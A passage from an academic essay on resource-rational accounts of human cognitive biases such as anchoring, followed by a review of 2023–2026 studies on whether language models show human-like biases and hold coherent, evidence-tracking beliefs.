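Fay should trust the satnav even if timing her journeys is no trouble. Another defence of bias is that thinking takes time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths turn this into a method for studying the mind, resource-rational analysis, by applying Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people. They define the best heuristic for a person to use as:

h* = argmax [E(u(result)) − E(cost)], where h ranges over H_B

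H_B is the set of heuristics that a particular brain can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the judgement that the heuristic produces. The second is the expected value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, learning and development have already solved this equation for most decisions. They don't expect the solution to be perfect, because these processes had limited information about the world too. They therefore also define a more lenient standard, based on how well a heuristic does on average across all environments that fit the available information.

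Their method has five steps, which can be illustrated with anchoring. The researcher first describes the problem and its ideal solution, in this case estimating an unknown number as accurately as the person's knowledge allows. She then proposes a kind of procedure the mind might use and the resources it would need. Lieder and his colleagues suppose that people start from a guess and repeatedly consider changing it. They accept or reject each change at random, but are more likely to accept guesses that fit what they know. With enough time this would lead to the ideal answer, but every change takes time.

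The third step is to find the procedure of this kind that best balances accuracy against the computation it takes. Here, the researcher works out how many changes a person should make before stopping. She then compares the model's predictions with what people do. Finally, if the predictions are wrong and her assumptions are not yet realistic enough, she revises her description of the problem or of the mind and starts again. In *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring* (2012), Lieder and two colleagues found that the procedure can support reasonably accurate decisions long before it reaches the ideal answer, so it may be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the starting point.

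In a simplified version, an agent's first guess is wrong by 100, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the error after n adjustments is 100 × 0.8^n. The agent loses 1 point for every unit of error left at the end and 2 points for each adjustment. The eleventh adjustment is worth making because it reduces the error from 10.7 to 8.6, which saves slightly more than 2 points. The twelfth would save only 1.7, so the agent should stop after 11. If the agent loses 4 points for each adjustment, it should stop after 8, with an error of 16.8.

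If the true number is 150, an agent that starts at 50 and makes 11 adjustments reaches 141.4, and one that starts at 250 reaches 158.6. Each estimate is too close to its anchor, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found. The agent does not know how large its error is or how fast it shrinks, since otherwise it could jump straight to the truth. It therefore can't make more adjustments when its anchor is further away. If it always makes 11, it keeps 8.6 per cent of its original error, so its bias grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the truth.

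### Do people adjust more when it pays?

If people trade accuracy against time, they should adjust their initial guesses more when errors are penalized heavily and less when time is penalized heavily. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, but excluded six of them for misunderstanding the task. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten past days and then predicted when it would leave on others. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither. With both penalties, someone who took 1.5 seconds and was wrong by 2 units would earn 100 − 45 − 20 = 35 points.

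Lieder and colleagues inferred each participant's starting guess from the pattern of their answers. They then estimated how far the participant had moved from that guess towards the actual departure time, as a percentage of the whole distance:

| | No charge for errors | Charge for errors |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

On average, charging for time reduced the adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 per cent, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6 to 50.1 per cent. In a second experiment, Lieder and colleagues supplied the anchor by first asking whether the bus would leave before or after a particular time. Participants predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 minutes after a low one. Charging for time again reduced their adjustments, from 37.2 to 28.2 per cent.

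The differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages. Because the departure times were partly random, even a perfect forecaster would have overestimated the shortest delays and underestimated the longest, and the analysis would have counted these errors as insufficient adjustment. But randomness can't explain why the same people adjusted less when they had to pay for time.

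The results do not fit the theory perfectly. Wesslen, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations*, explain that people should make no adjustments when time is costly and errors are free, but participants in the first experiment still moved about a fifth of the way. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two levels of each cost, so people may simply switch between a fast mode and a careful one. Many other theories would also predict that people take more trouble when errors cost them more, although Lieder and colleagues report that detailed comparisons favour their model over its rivals.

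Lieder (2020) claims to refute the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational. These two experiments support the weaker claim that people respond in the right direction to how much time and error matter. They don't show that people strike the best balance between the two.

### Can the right costs excuse any error?

Suppose the agent in the simplified example stops after only three adjustments, with an error of 51.2. The third adjustment reduced the error by 12.8, and a fourth would reduce it by 10.2. Stopping there is therefore optimal, however careless it looks, if an adjustment must reduce the error by at least 11 to be worth making. Someone who is free to choose this threshold afterwards can make any stopping point optimal.

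Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise this kind of worry in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They complain that the approach assumes limited time to explain decisions, limited memory to explain remembering, and other limits elsewhere, which may lead to "just-so" theorising. They prefer a single constraint throughout, a limit on how much information a mental representation can carry.

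Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus go further in another commentary. They argue that calling people optimal within their limits is meaningless if anything about the brain can count as a limit, and explains little even if one specifies the limits. They point to people who drive drunk, die taking selfies, or forget to pull the ripcord of a parachute. They also accuse Lieder and Griffiths of explaining confirmation bias by narrowing its definition. One study that Lieder and Griffiths cite defines it as a tendency to test what one's current theory predicts, which can be a good strategy. But the term usually also covers ignoring and forgetting evidence against one's beliefs, as moon-landing deniers do, and Davis and Marcus say that no argument will convince them that this is rational.

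Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers cannot assume whatever limits they like. Ideally, researchers should measure people's limits separately, for example by testing working memory or how fast people process information. If they have to infer the limits from the behaviour they want to explain, they should judge the model by whether it predicts something else. Lieder and Griffiths reject the idea of a single constraint because a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. But they admit that people's limits are hard to measure, which can make their models hard to falsify in practice.

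They have less to say about drunk drivers. They argue that people can get by with shallow or mistaken beliefs about subjects that rarely affect their decisions, such as astronomy, but driving is not such a subject. They also concede that their approach is hard to apply where people have not had time to adapt. That lack of time might explain why people misjudge the dangers of cars and cameras, but it doesn't show that their judgment is good.

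A fair test of the agent that stopped after three adjustments would keep the cost of each adjustment at 11 and change something else, such as the cost of error. If each unit of error now costs 2, the agent should make six adjustments and stop with an error of 26.2. If it still stops after three, the cost of adjusting was not the right explanation.

Lieder and Griffiths describe research that comes close to this kind of test. Suppose one lever pays out 70 per cent of the time and another pays out the other 30 per cent. People often pull the first lever about 70 per cent of the time and the second about 30 per cent, which wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time, although always pulling the first would win 70 per cent. Vul and colleagues showed that people would choose this way if they imagined the outcome once and acted on the result. They calculated that imagining it only once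 is optimal if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. Their model also predicts that when more money is at stake, people will imagine more outcomes and so choose the better lever more often. Other researchers have found that people do choose it more often when the stakes are higher.

A computer search for the best ways of choosing between gambles provided a stricter test. It found a strategy that no one had described before: look only at the most probable outcome and take the first gamble that pays enough if that outcome occurs. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy on the problems where it is optimal.

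People also fall short by this approach's standard, so it doesn't justify every bias. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence than they need for the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. In a planning task, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55 per cent of the time.

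### Telling a shortcut from a fault

In his commentary, the philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why a departure from resource rationality should count as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths answer that their standard gets its authority from expected utility theory, since an agent that meets the standard gets as much of what it values as its limits allow. They also suggest that psychologists should use the term "cognitive bias" only for violations of resource rationality, not for violations of logic or probability theory. This seems unwise, because then no one could say that a bias was worth having. It is clearer to measure bias against a stated norm and ask separately whether the bias is a fault.

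A bias can reasonably be considered a fault if another procedure available to the agent would have served it better overall, across the range of cases where it uses the current one, even after accounting for any extra time and effort. If no better procedure was available, the bias is part of a justified shortcut. Anyone applying this criterion has to establish the time and effort required, the range of cases and the available procedures independently of the error they want to excuse or condemn.

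By this criterion, Fay is justified in relying on the satnav after four journeys, but not after she has timed 36. People who choose the second statement about Linda are at fault if they understood the question as Tversky and Kahneman meant it, because comparing the two statements takes only a moment. If they understood "probable" as "plausible", they may have answered a different question correctly.

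Anchoring on the wheel of fortune is harder to judge. The effort of adjusting may justify stopping early, but it doesn't explain why anyone should start from a random number when they could start from their own rough idea of the answer. Perhaps the numbers mentioned in a question are usually informative, so starting from them is a good habit. Even then, Pollock's point about built-in modules applies. Someone who realises that this number came from a wheel and could easily set it aside is at fault if she doesn't.

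A justified shortcut can also become a fault when the agent learns more about its own errors. Gita may have no better way to judge a parcel's weight than lifting it. But once someone tells her that her guesses are 200 grams too heavy on average, she should subtract 200 grams, since doing so takes almost no effort.

A justified shortcut can still produce a false belief. The agent that starts at 50 and stops after 11 adjustments may conclude that the number is 141.4 when it is 150. It was right to stop, but it should allow for the error that stopping early is likely to leave. It may also have to start thinking again if it needs the number for something more important. If the penalty for each unit of error rises from 1 to 10, and the penalty for each adjustment stays at 2, the agent should make ten more adjustments, which would reduce its error to 0.9.

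## Do language models show the same biases as people?

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, classic questions from psychological research on human judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, recounts that GPT-3 made several of the same errors as people. Also in 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. So even then, whether a language model showed the same biases as people depended on the model.

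The answer also depends on which errors are counted. If people estimate too high after seeing a large number, a model that estimates too low after seeing the same number is also biased, but in the opposite direction. A test for only human errors would miss this bias.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions from human experiments, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They classified each answer as rational, human-like or other. A human-like answer is an irrational one that matches most people's answers in earlier experiments.

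One of the preference questions has two parts. First, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another $1,000. Then you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

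The table gives the number of questions on which each family's largest model gave mostly human-like or mostly rational answers.

| Model | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

As models grew, their preferences became more human-like and their beliefs more rational. Smaller and older models tended to show the opposite pattern. For example, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions.

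Bini and colleagues found mostly similar results in a forecasting task. They showed the models a series of numbers in which part of each value carries over to the next, and asked them to predict later values. People overestimate how much carries over, and so did the smaller models. The large models were about right when forecasting one step ahead, but they also overestimated the carryover when forecasting five steps ahead or when told the formula behind the series.

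The classification is slightly stricter than expected utility theory. In the $1,000 question, only choosing the safe option in both parts counts as rational. A model that gambled in both parts would be just as consistent, since the theory allows an agent to like risk, but its answer would count as "other". This probably had little effect on the totals, because the four largest models rarely gave such answers.

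Bini and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. On average, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second result is statistically weak. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce bias. Adding a summary of the human errors and telling the model to avoid them cut the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

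### Judging causes

Human biases are less common in models' judgements about causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students who answered the same questions for an earlier study. Each question was about two independent causes of one effect, much as rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet.

If Hugo sees a wet lawn and learns that the sprinkler was on, he should become less confident that it rained, because the sprinkler explains the water. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people usually do too little of it. If Hugo has not seen the lawn, learning about the sprinkler should not change his confidence that it rained, but for people it often does. Most of the models avoided both errors. They explained away much more strongly than the students did, and they treated the causes as independent when they had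 no information about the effect. A minority of the models, like people, made the second error.

Weak explaining away is not always a mistake, though. Dettki and colleagues fitted the answers with a formula that, if both causes are equally strong, comes to:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)^k

Here k is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each cause, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. In this example, rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.5. If m is 0.8, b is 0, and the lawn is wet with the sprinkler off, it must have rained. With the sprinkler on, the probability of rain is 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55, so explaining away lowers the probability by 0.45. But if m is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the probability of rain is only 0.64 with the sprinkler off and 0.55 with it on, a difference of 0.09. The students' average difference was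 about 0.1.

Someone who thinks that dew or a leaking hose might have wet the lawn should therefore answer much as the students did. The fitted values suggest that the students allowed more for unmentioned causes than most of the models did. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions did not say whether to ignore such causes, so the first "human bias" may partly be a different reading of the question, like reading "probable" as "plausible" in the Linda problem. The second bias is harder to justify, because the experimenters had told the students that the causes were independent.

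Many models became less reliable when Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the problems. Explaining away weakened and the second error became more common, though still less common than among the students. Asking for a chain of thought largely restored explaining away. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, hardly changed with any variation in the prompt. The students didn't see the versions with irrelevant text, so we don't know whether it would have affected them more than it affected the models.

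### Errors in logic

*Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?*

About 60 per cent of people say yes, but the conclusion does not follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica 2023) applies the erotetic theory of reasoning to language models. On this theory, people make the error because they treat the first statement as a question about which situation they are in, then take Sally's king as the answer and forget the other possibility.

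In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into a fallacy. They presented the problems as stories, such as an alchemist's notes on strange substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. The models scored 40.6 per cent on average, and individual scores ranged from 18.6 to 91.7 per cent.

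Stronger models, as ranked by users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena, did no better than weaker ones, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted fallacies. The rank correlation between strength and this share was 0.36. A straight-line fit gives a similar correlation, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the differences between models in this share. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's strength and how many fallacies it committed overall.

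Reversing the order of the premises corrected many fallacious answers, including 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's and 50 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The order makes no logical difference, but it affects people as well. The comparison with people is still indirect, because no one gave these 383 problems to human participants. The theory has predicted human errors on other problems, and the comparison uses its predictions in place of human answers. The low scores also don't show how well models reason in general, because the software kept only problems that should produce a fallacy.

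### Does more thinking reduce bias?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. If human biases come from fast, intuitive judgement, and a chain of thought works like careful deliberation, reasoning models should be less biased, and longer chains should reduce bias further. Kraishan tested this prediction with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases.

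Each scenario had a plain version and a version with something added that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times for each version. Kraishan calculated the bias as:

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) ÷ (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the mean answers with and without the addition, and n is the number of options. The sign k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. If people tend to move up an 11-option scale and a model's average rises from 4 to 6, its score is 0.2.

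The test covered seven models from four families and took 12,350 calls. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Kraishan compared the same model with thinking switched on and off. Thinking cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model, so he compared them with sibling models that do not produce a chain of thought. The reasoning models were not reliably less biased in any family. Ignoring the direction of the shift, their scores were on average 0.031 larger than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could easily be zero.

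Kraishan also varied the thinking budget, the amount of text a model may write before answering. He requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, because the service converted each limit into the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often used tokens even when the limit was 0. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used, and found no model whose bias reliably fell as it used more. The test did not cover reasoning much longer than 3,400 tokens.

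The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because one has already invested) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
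| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Kraishan found that only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, and it did so in all seven models. The framing effect was reliably reversed. Escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion were also reversed in every model, but with only five scenarios for each bias, Kraishan could not rule out that the choice of scenarios caused these three reversals.

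I doubt that all these reversals are biases. Kraishan says the added material is irrelevant to the right choice, so an unbiased agent would score zero. But he also says that an agent that maximised expected value would show the same reversal on the loss-aversion scenarios. If so, a score far below zero on those scenarios may reflect correct arithmetic. His comparison of reasoning models with their counterparts ignores the sign of the score, so it could count better arithmetic as more bias. This objection does not affect anchoring, where a shift towards an irrelevant number is an error by any sensible norm.

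Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring scenarios. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect, and the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Why studies disagree about anchoring

Other researchers have found less anchoring, or found that reasoning reduces it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, report that anchoring is common in language models and that reasoning offers "some mitigation". Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found almost no anchoring in models asked to answer as particular people.

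Much of the second disagreement comes from the difference in tasks. Zhang and Ma asked about the number of African countries, and one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct figure of 54 in 99.95 per cent of its answers. A model that can recall the answer does not have to estimate it. The management scenarios in Kraishan's test had no well-known answer to recall.

Confidence may protect a model from anchoring more than knowledge does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. The paper concludes that anchoring depends on how strongly a model favors its current answer. That would explain why models resist anchors on familiar facts but not on sales forecasts. It also suggests that reasoning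 could reduce anchoring on questions where a few steps of working lead to a definite answer. Huang and colleagues used their own questions and measures, so the two results on reasoning need not conflict.

A measure can also make reasoning look more helpful than it is. Kraishan mentions a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, one of them DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases. If a test counts only shifts in the human direction as bias, a model with a framing score of −0.3 passes, even though the wording shifts its answers as much as those of a model that scores +0.3.

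Researchers sometimes use "anchoring" to mean a failure to revise a conclusion, which a model could show without ever being swayed by an irrelevant number. *DERELAB* (2026) counts a model as anchored if it keeps its first prediction after new information has changed the right answer. GPT-5.1 did this in 43 per cent of such conversations on one kind of reasoning and 5 per cent on another.

### How current the evidence is

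None of these experiments included the most capable models available in October 2026. The table lists the strongest or newest models in each of the main studies, and what each study used as its human comparison.

| Study | Models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | Majority answers in earlier experiments |
| Richardson and colleagues | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Predictions of a theory |
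| Dettki and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 students |
| Zhang and Ma | DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B | A large human survey sample |
| Kraishan | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Direction of known human effects |

The age of the models matters most for Bini and colleagues' finding that preferences become more human-like as models grow. Developers have since released several newer generations, and we can't assume the trend holds for them. The newer models Kraishan tested tended away from human loss aversion and framing effects. Zhang and Ma tested whether six models reproduced 16 effects that Toubia and colleagues had observed in a human sample, and five of the models reproduced only five to seven. The sunk-cost effect, which is closely related to escalation of commitment, was reversed in five of the six.

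The sixth model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 effects, including the human sunk-cost effect. So newer models are not all biased in the same direction, and one model's results are a poor predictor of another's. A company that wants to know whether its model is biased has to test that model, preferably on the kind of decision the model will make.

### Where the biases come from

Models may share human biases because they learn from human writing, which is full of errors. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested a similar idea by describing human behaviour in the prompt. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people had chosen, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so this is no evidence that people prefer Tenits. Both models still favoured Tenits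 in their own choices, and GPT-4o said in every response that people preferred them.

The models also copied behaviour they read about, regardless of how good the evidence for it was. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them descriptions of an invented experiment in which people were either averse to losses or unusually willing to risk them. GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading that people were averse to losses, and it made little difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

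Models copied the behaviour they read about even when it was described as a bias. Without any paper to read, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of equal gains, so it would accept a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. After it read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, the weight rose to 1.79, so it would refuse the toss even if the loss were only $4. With the full paper, the weight was 1.52. Qwen's weight changed much less. This experiment is less convincing than the others because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which they could have taken as an instruction to answer like the people in the paper. But Bini and colleagues told their models to avoid the errors described, and those models also gave more human-like answers.

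These experiments show that models copy human behaviour described in text they have just been given, but not that they picked up human errors this way during training, when descriptions of those errors were mixed in with billions of other sentences. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts.

Training on people's preferences is another possible cause, but researchers disagree about the direction of its effect. Bini and colleagues suggest that it makes models' preferences more human, because people reward answers that resemble their own. Kraishan suggests that it may have pushed models past neutrality into the opposite bias, because developers reward answers that sound rational. Both could be right, but about different models, and neither study varied the training. The most direct evidence Kraishan cites comes from Itzhak and colleagues, who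 found that training a model to follow instructions can introduce biases it did not have before.

The experiments with premise order and irrelevant sentences show that wording has its own effect on models' answers. In a follow-up, Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o to decide about a whole list of gambles at once instead of one by one. The model then copied people's loss aversion only where doing so did not lower its expected value. Since the bias depended on how the questions were arranged, it is not much like a fixed trait.

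Finally, the test may have been in a model's training data. A model that has memorized a famous experiment might reproduce either the correct answer or the typical human one, so the results could be distorted in either direction. Bini and colleagues used the original questions, so memorization could have affected their results. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, kept the African countries question only as a check and based his rankings on less familiar questions. He also measured the probability that each model assigned to every percentage from 0 to 100. High anchors mostly shifted probability towards higher percentages, so anchoring is not just recall of a well-known experiment. But his six models were small and old, and the largest was Llama 2 7B.

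### Do limited resources explain a model's biases?

People may anchor because further adjustment isn't worth the time. That explanation doesn't easily apply to a language model. A model that answers directly does roughly the same amount of computation per token whether the question is easy or hard, so it can't save computation by stopping early.

A reasoning model can stop thinking early. If it anchors because it stops adjusting its estimate too soon, it should anchor less when it thinks for longer. In the bus experiment, people adjusted further when there was no penalty for taking longer. Kraishan found no such change in reasoning models, which counts against the explanation, although a model might spend its extra tokens on something other than adjusting its estimate. A closer test would copy the bus experiment by penalizing a model separately for errors and for tokens.

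Bounded optimality offers a different explanation, based on the fact that a language model is first trained to predict text. If a transcript describes a woman who watches a wheel stop at 65 and then estimates a percentage, the best prediction of her estimate is higher than if the wheel had stopped at 10, because people anchor. A model that raises its prediction is using the evidence well. But if the same tendency carries over to questions people ask it directly, the model makes an error that a shortage of time or memory doesn't explain.

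This conjecture would by itself also predict human-like framing effects and loss aversion, which Kraishan's models did not show. But it fits the copying that Yechiam and Tarabeih observed, and it affects whether the bias is a fault. A person who stops adjusting early may save time that matters more than the lost accuracy, whereas a model that copies the loss aversion of 43 strangers saves nothing and could have chosen better by ignoring them.

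## Do language models have beliefs that fit together and follow the evidence?

Experiments on bias mostly examine one answer at a time. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease, the figure might express a belief that also shapes its advice about the patient, or it might have no connection to anything else the model writes. Researchers compare many answers about the same case to find out which.

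### What counts as having a belief

Interpretationists think a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer works. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) applies a similar view, Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, to language models. On this view, belief depends on stable patterns in what a system does and is disposed to do, whatever the system is made of.

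Both views may attribute beliefs too readily. A spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from her age and blood pressure, and recommend a test if the risk is above 20 per cent. The risk figure would predict its recommendations perfectly, but few people would say the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet uses the figure only to recommend tests, whereas a believer can use the same belief to answer questions, place bets and make plans.

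Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein require more than predictable behaviour to credit a system with beliefs. According to Freedman and Toni, their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the supposed beliefs should mostly be true, fit together, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the system does.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist hypothesis on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had one unknown fact. In the medical domain, the model saw a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, the unknown was which of two conditions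 in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

For every case they collected 16 outputs. One was a probability, two were choices from five-point scales, and thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that she was ill. They then supposed that a single hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16. For each kind of decision, the chance of a "yes" was:

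logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, the model chooses "yes" 20 per cent of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β makes the change more abrupt, and a perfectly consistent agent would switch from never choosing "yes" to always choosing it at its threshold. Without some restriction of this kind, the exercise would be uninformative, because a single number with enough digits could encode any set of 16 answers.

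Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. In the held-out cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. For the strongest models, the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. When two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

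Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the formula on two domains and used it to predict decisions in the third, worded in a way the formula had never covered. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones. This is better evidence of belief than the main result because the same kind of number explains behaviour in medicine, a party game and social science, which partly answers the spreadsheet objection. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything.

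They also found that one direct question is often enough. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined.

### The same policy in three wordings

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in groups of three, and the three decisions in each group should get the same answer. In one version, the instruction was to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. In another, missing a sick patient counted as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, the model could take a bet that would gain 2 points if the patient was ill and lose 1 if she was not.

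To see why these are the same policy, let p be the model's credence that the patient is ill, and let a missed case cost r times as much as a false alarm. Screening has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if she is healthy. Not screening has an expected cost of rp. The model should therefore screen if:

rp ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/(r + 1)

If r is 2, the threshold is one third. At a credence of 0.4, screening has an expected loss of 0.6 and not screening has one of 0.8, so the model should screen. At a credence of 0.2, the expected losses are 0.8 and 0.4, so it should not. The bet has an expected gain of rp − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when screening has the lower expected loss. Smolin and Wilder also used values of 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

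The strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the wording made little difference to it. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to screen on equivalent terms. That need not be irrational, since a risk-averse agent would do the same, but one cannot infer a weaker model's threshold from its instructions. They suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief, because their answers rise and fall together, but not ones that work as probabilities, much as a person can be surer of one thing than another without having a number for either.

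It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient, although answers in one usually still helped to predict answers in the other.

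### Could the reported probability explain the decision?

Inferring someone's beliefs from their choices normally requires knowing what they want. A doctor who orders a test may think disease is likely, or may think it unlikely but be very afraid of missing it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to check a model's reported probabilities without knowing its utilities.

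Their method tests two consequences of the hypothesis that the reported probability is the belief behind the decision. One is that the decision should provide no information about whether the patient is ill beyond that in the probability. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent probability of disease for each of 100 patients, diagnoses disease in 50 of them and clears the rest. If 25 of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill and only 5 of the others, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports. A preference about errors could not explain this, because a doctor relying on the reported probability, however cautious, would make the same decision for all 100 patients, apart from chance.

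The other consequence is that as the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues checked whether any assignment of values would make this shift run steadily in one direction, without assuming beforehand which actions those were.

They proved that if both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with exactly those beliefs would produce the same data. "Nearly rational" includes agents that choose with some randomness, and agents like Ortega and Braun's that are penalised for departing from a default. But the agent's utilities must depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. If they could also depend on the patient's other details, any behaviour would count as rational, because it could be explained by a preference, such as a liking for diagnosing people over 60.

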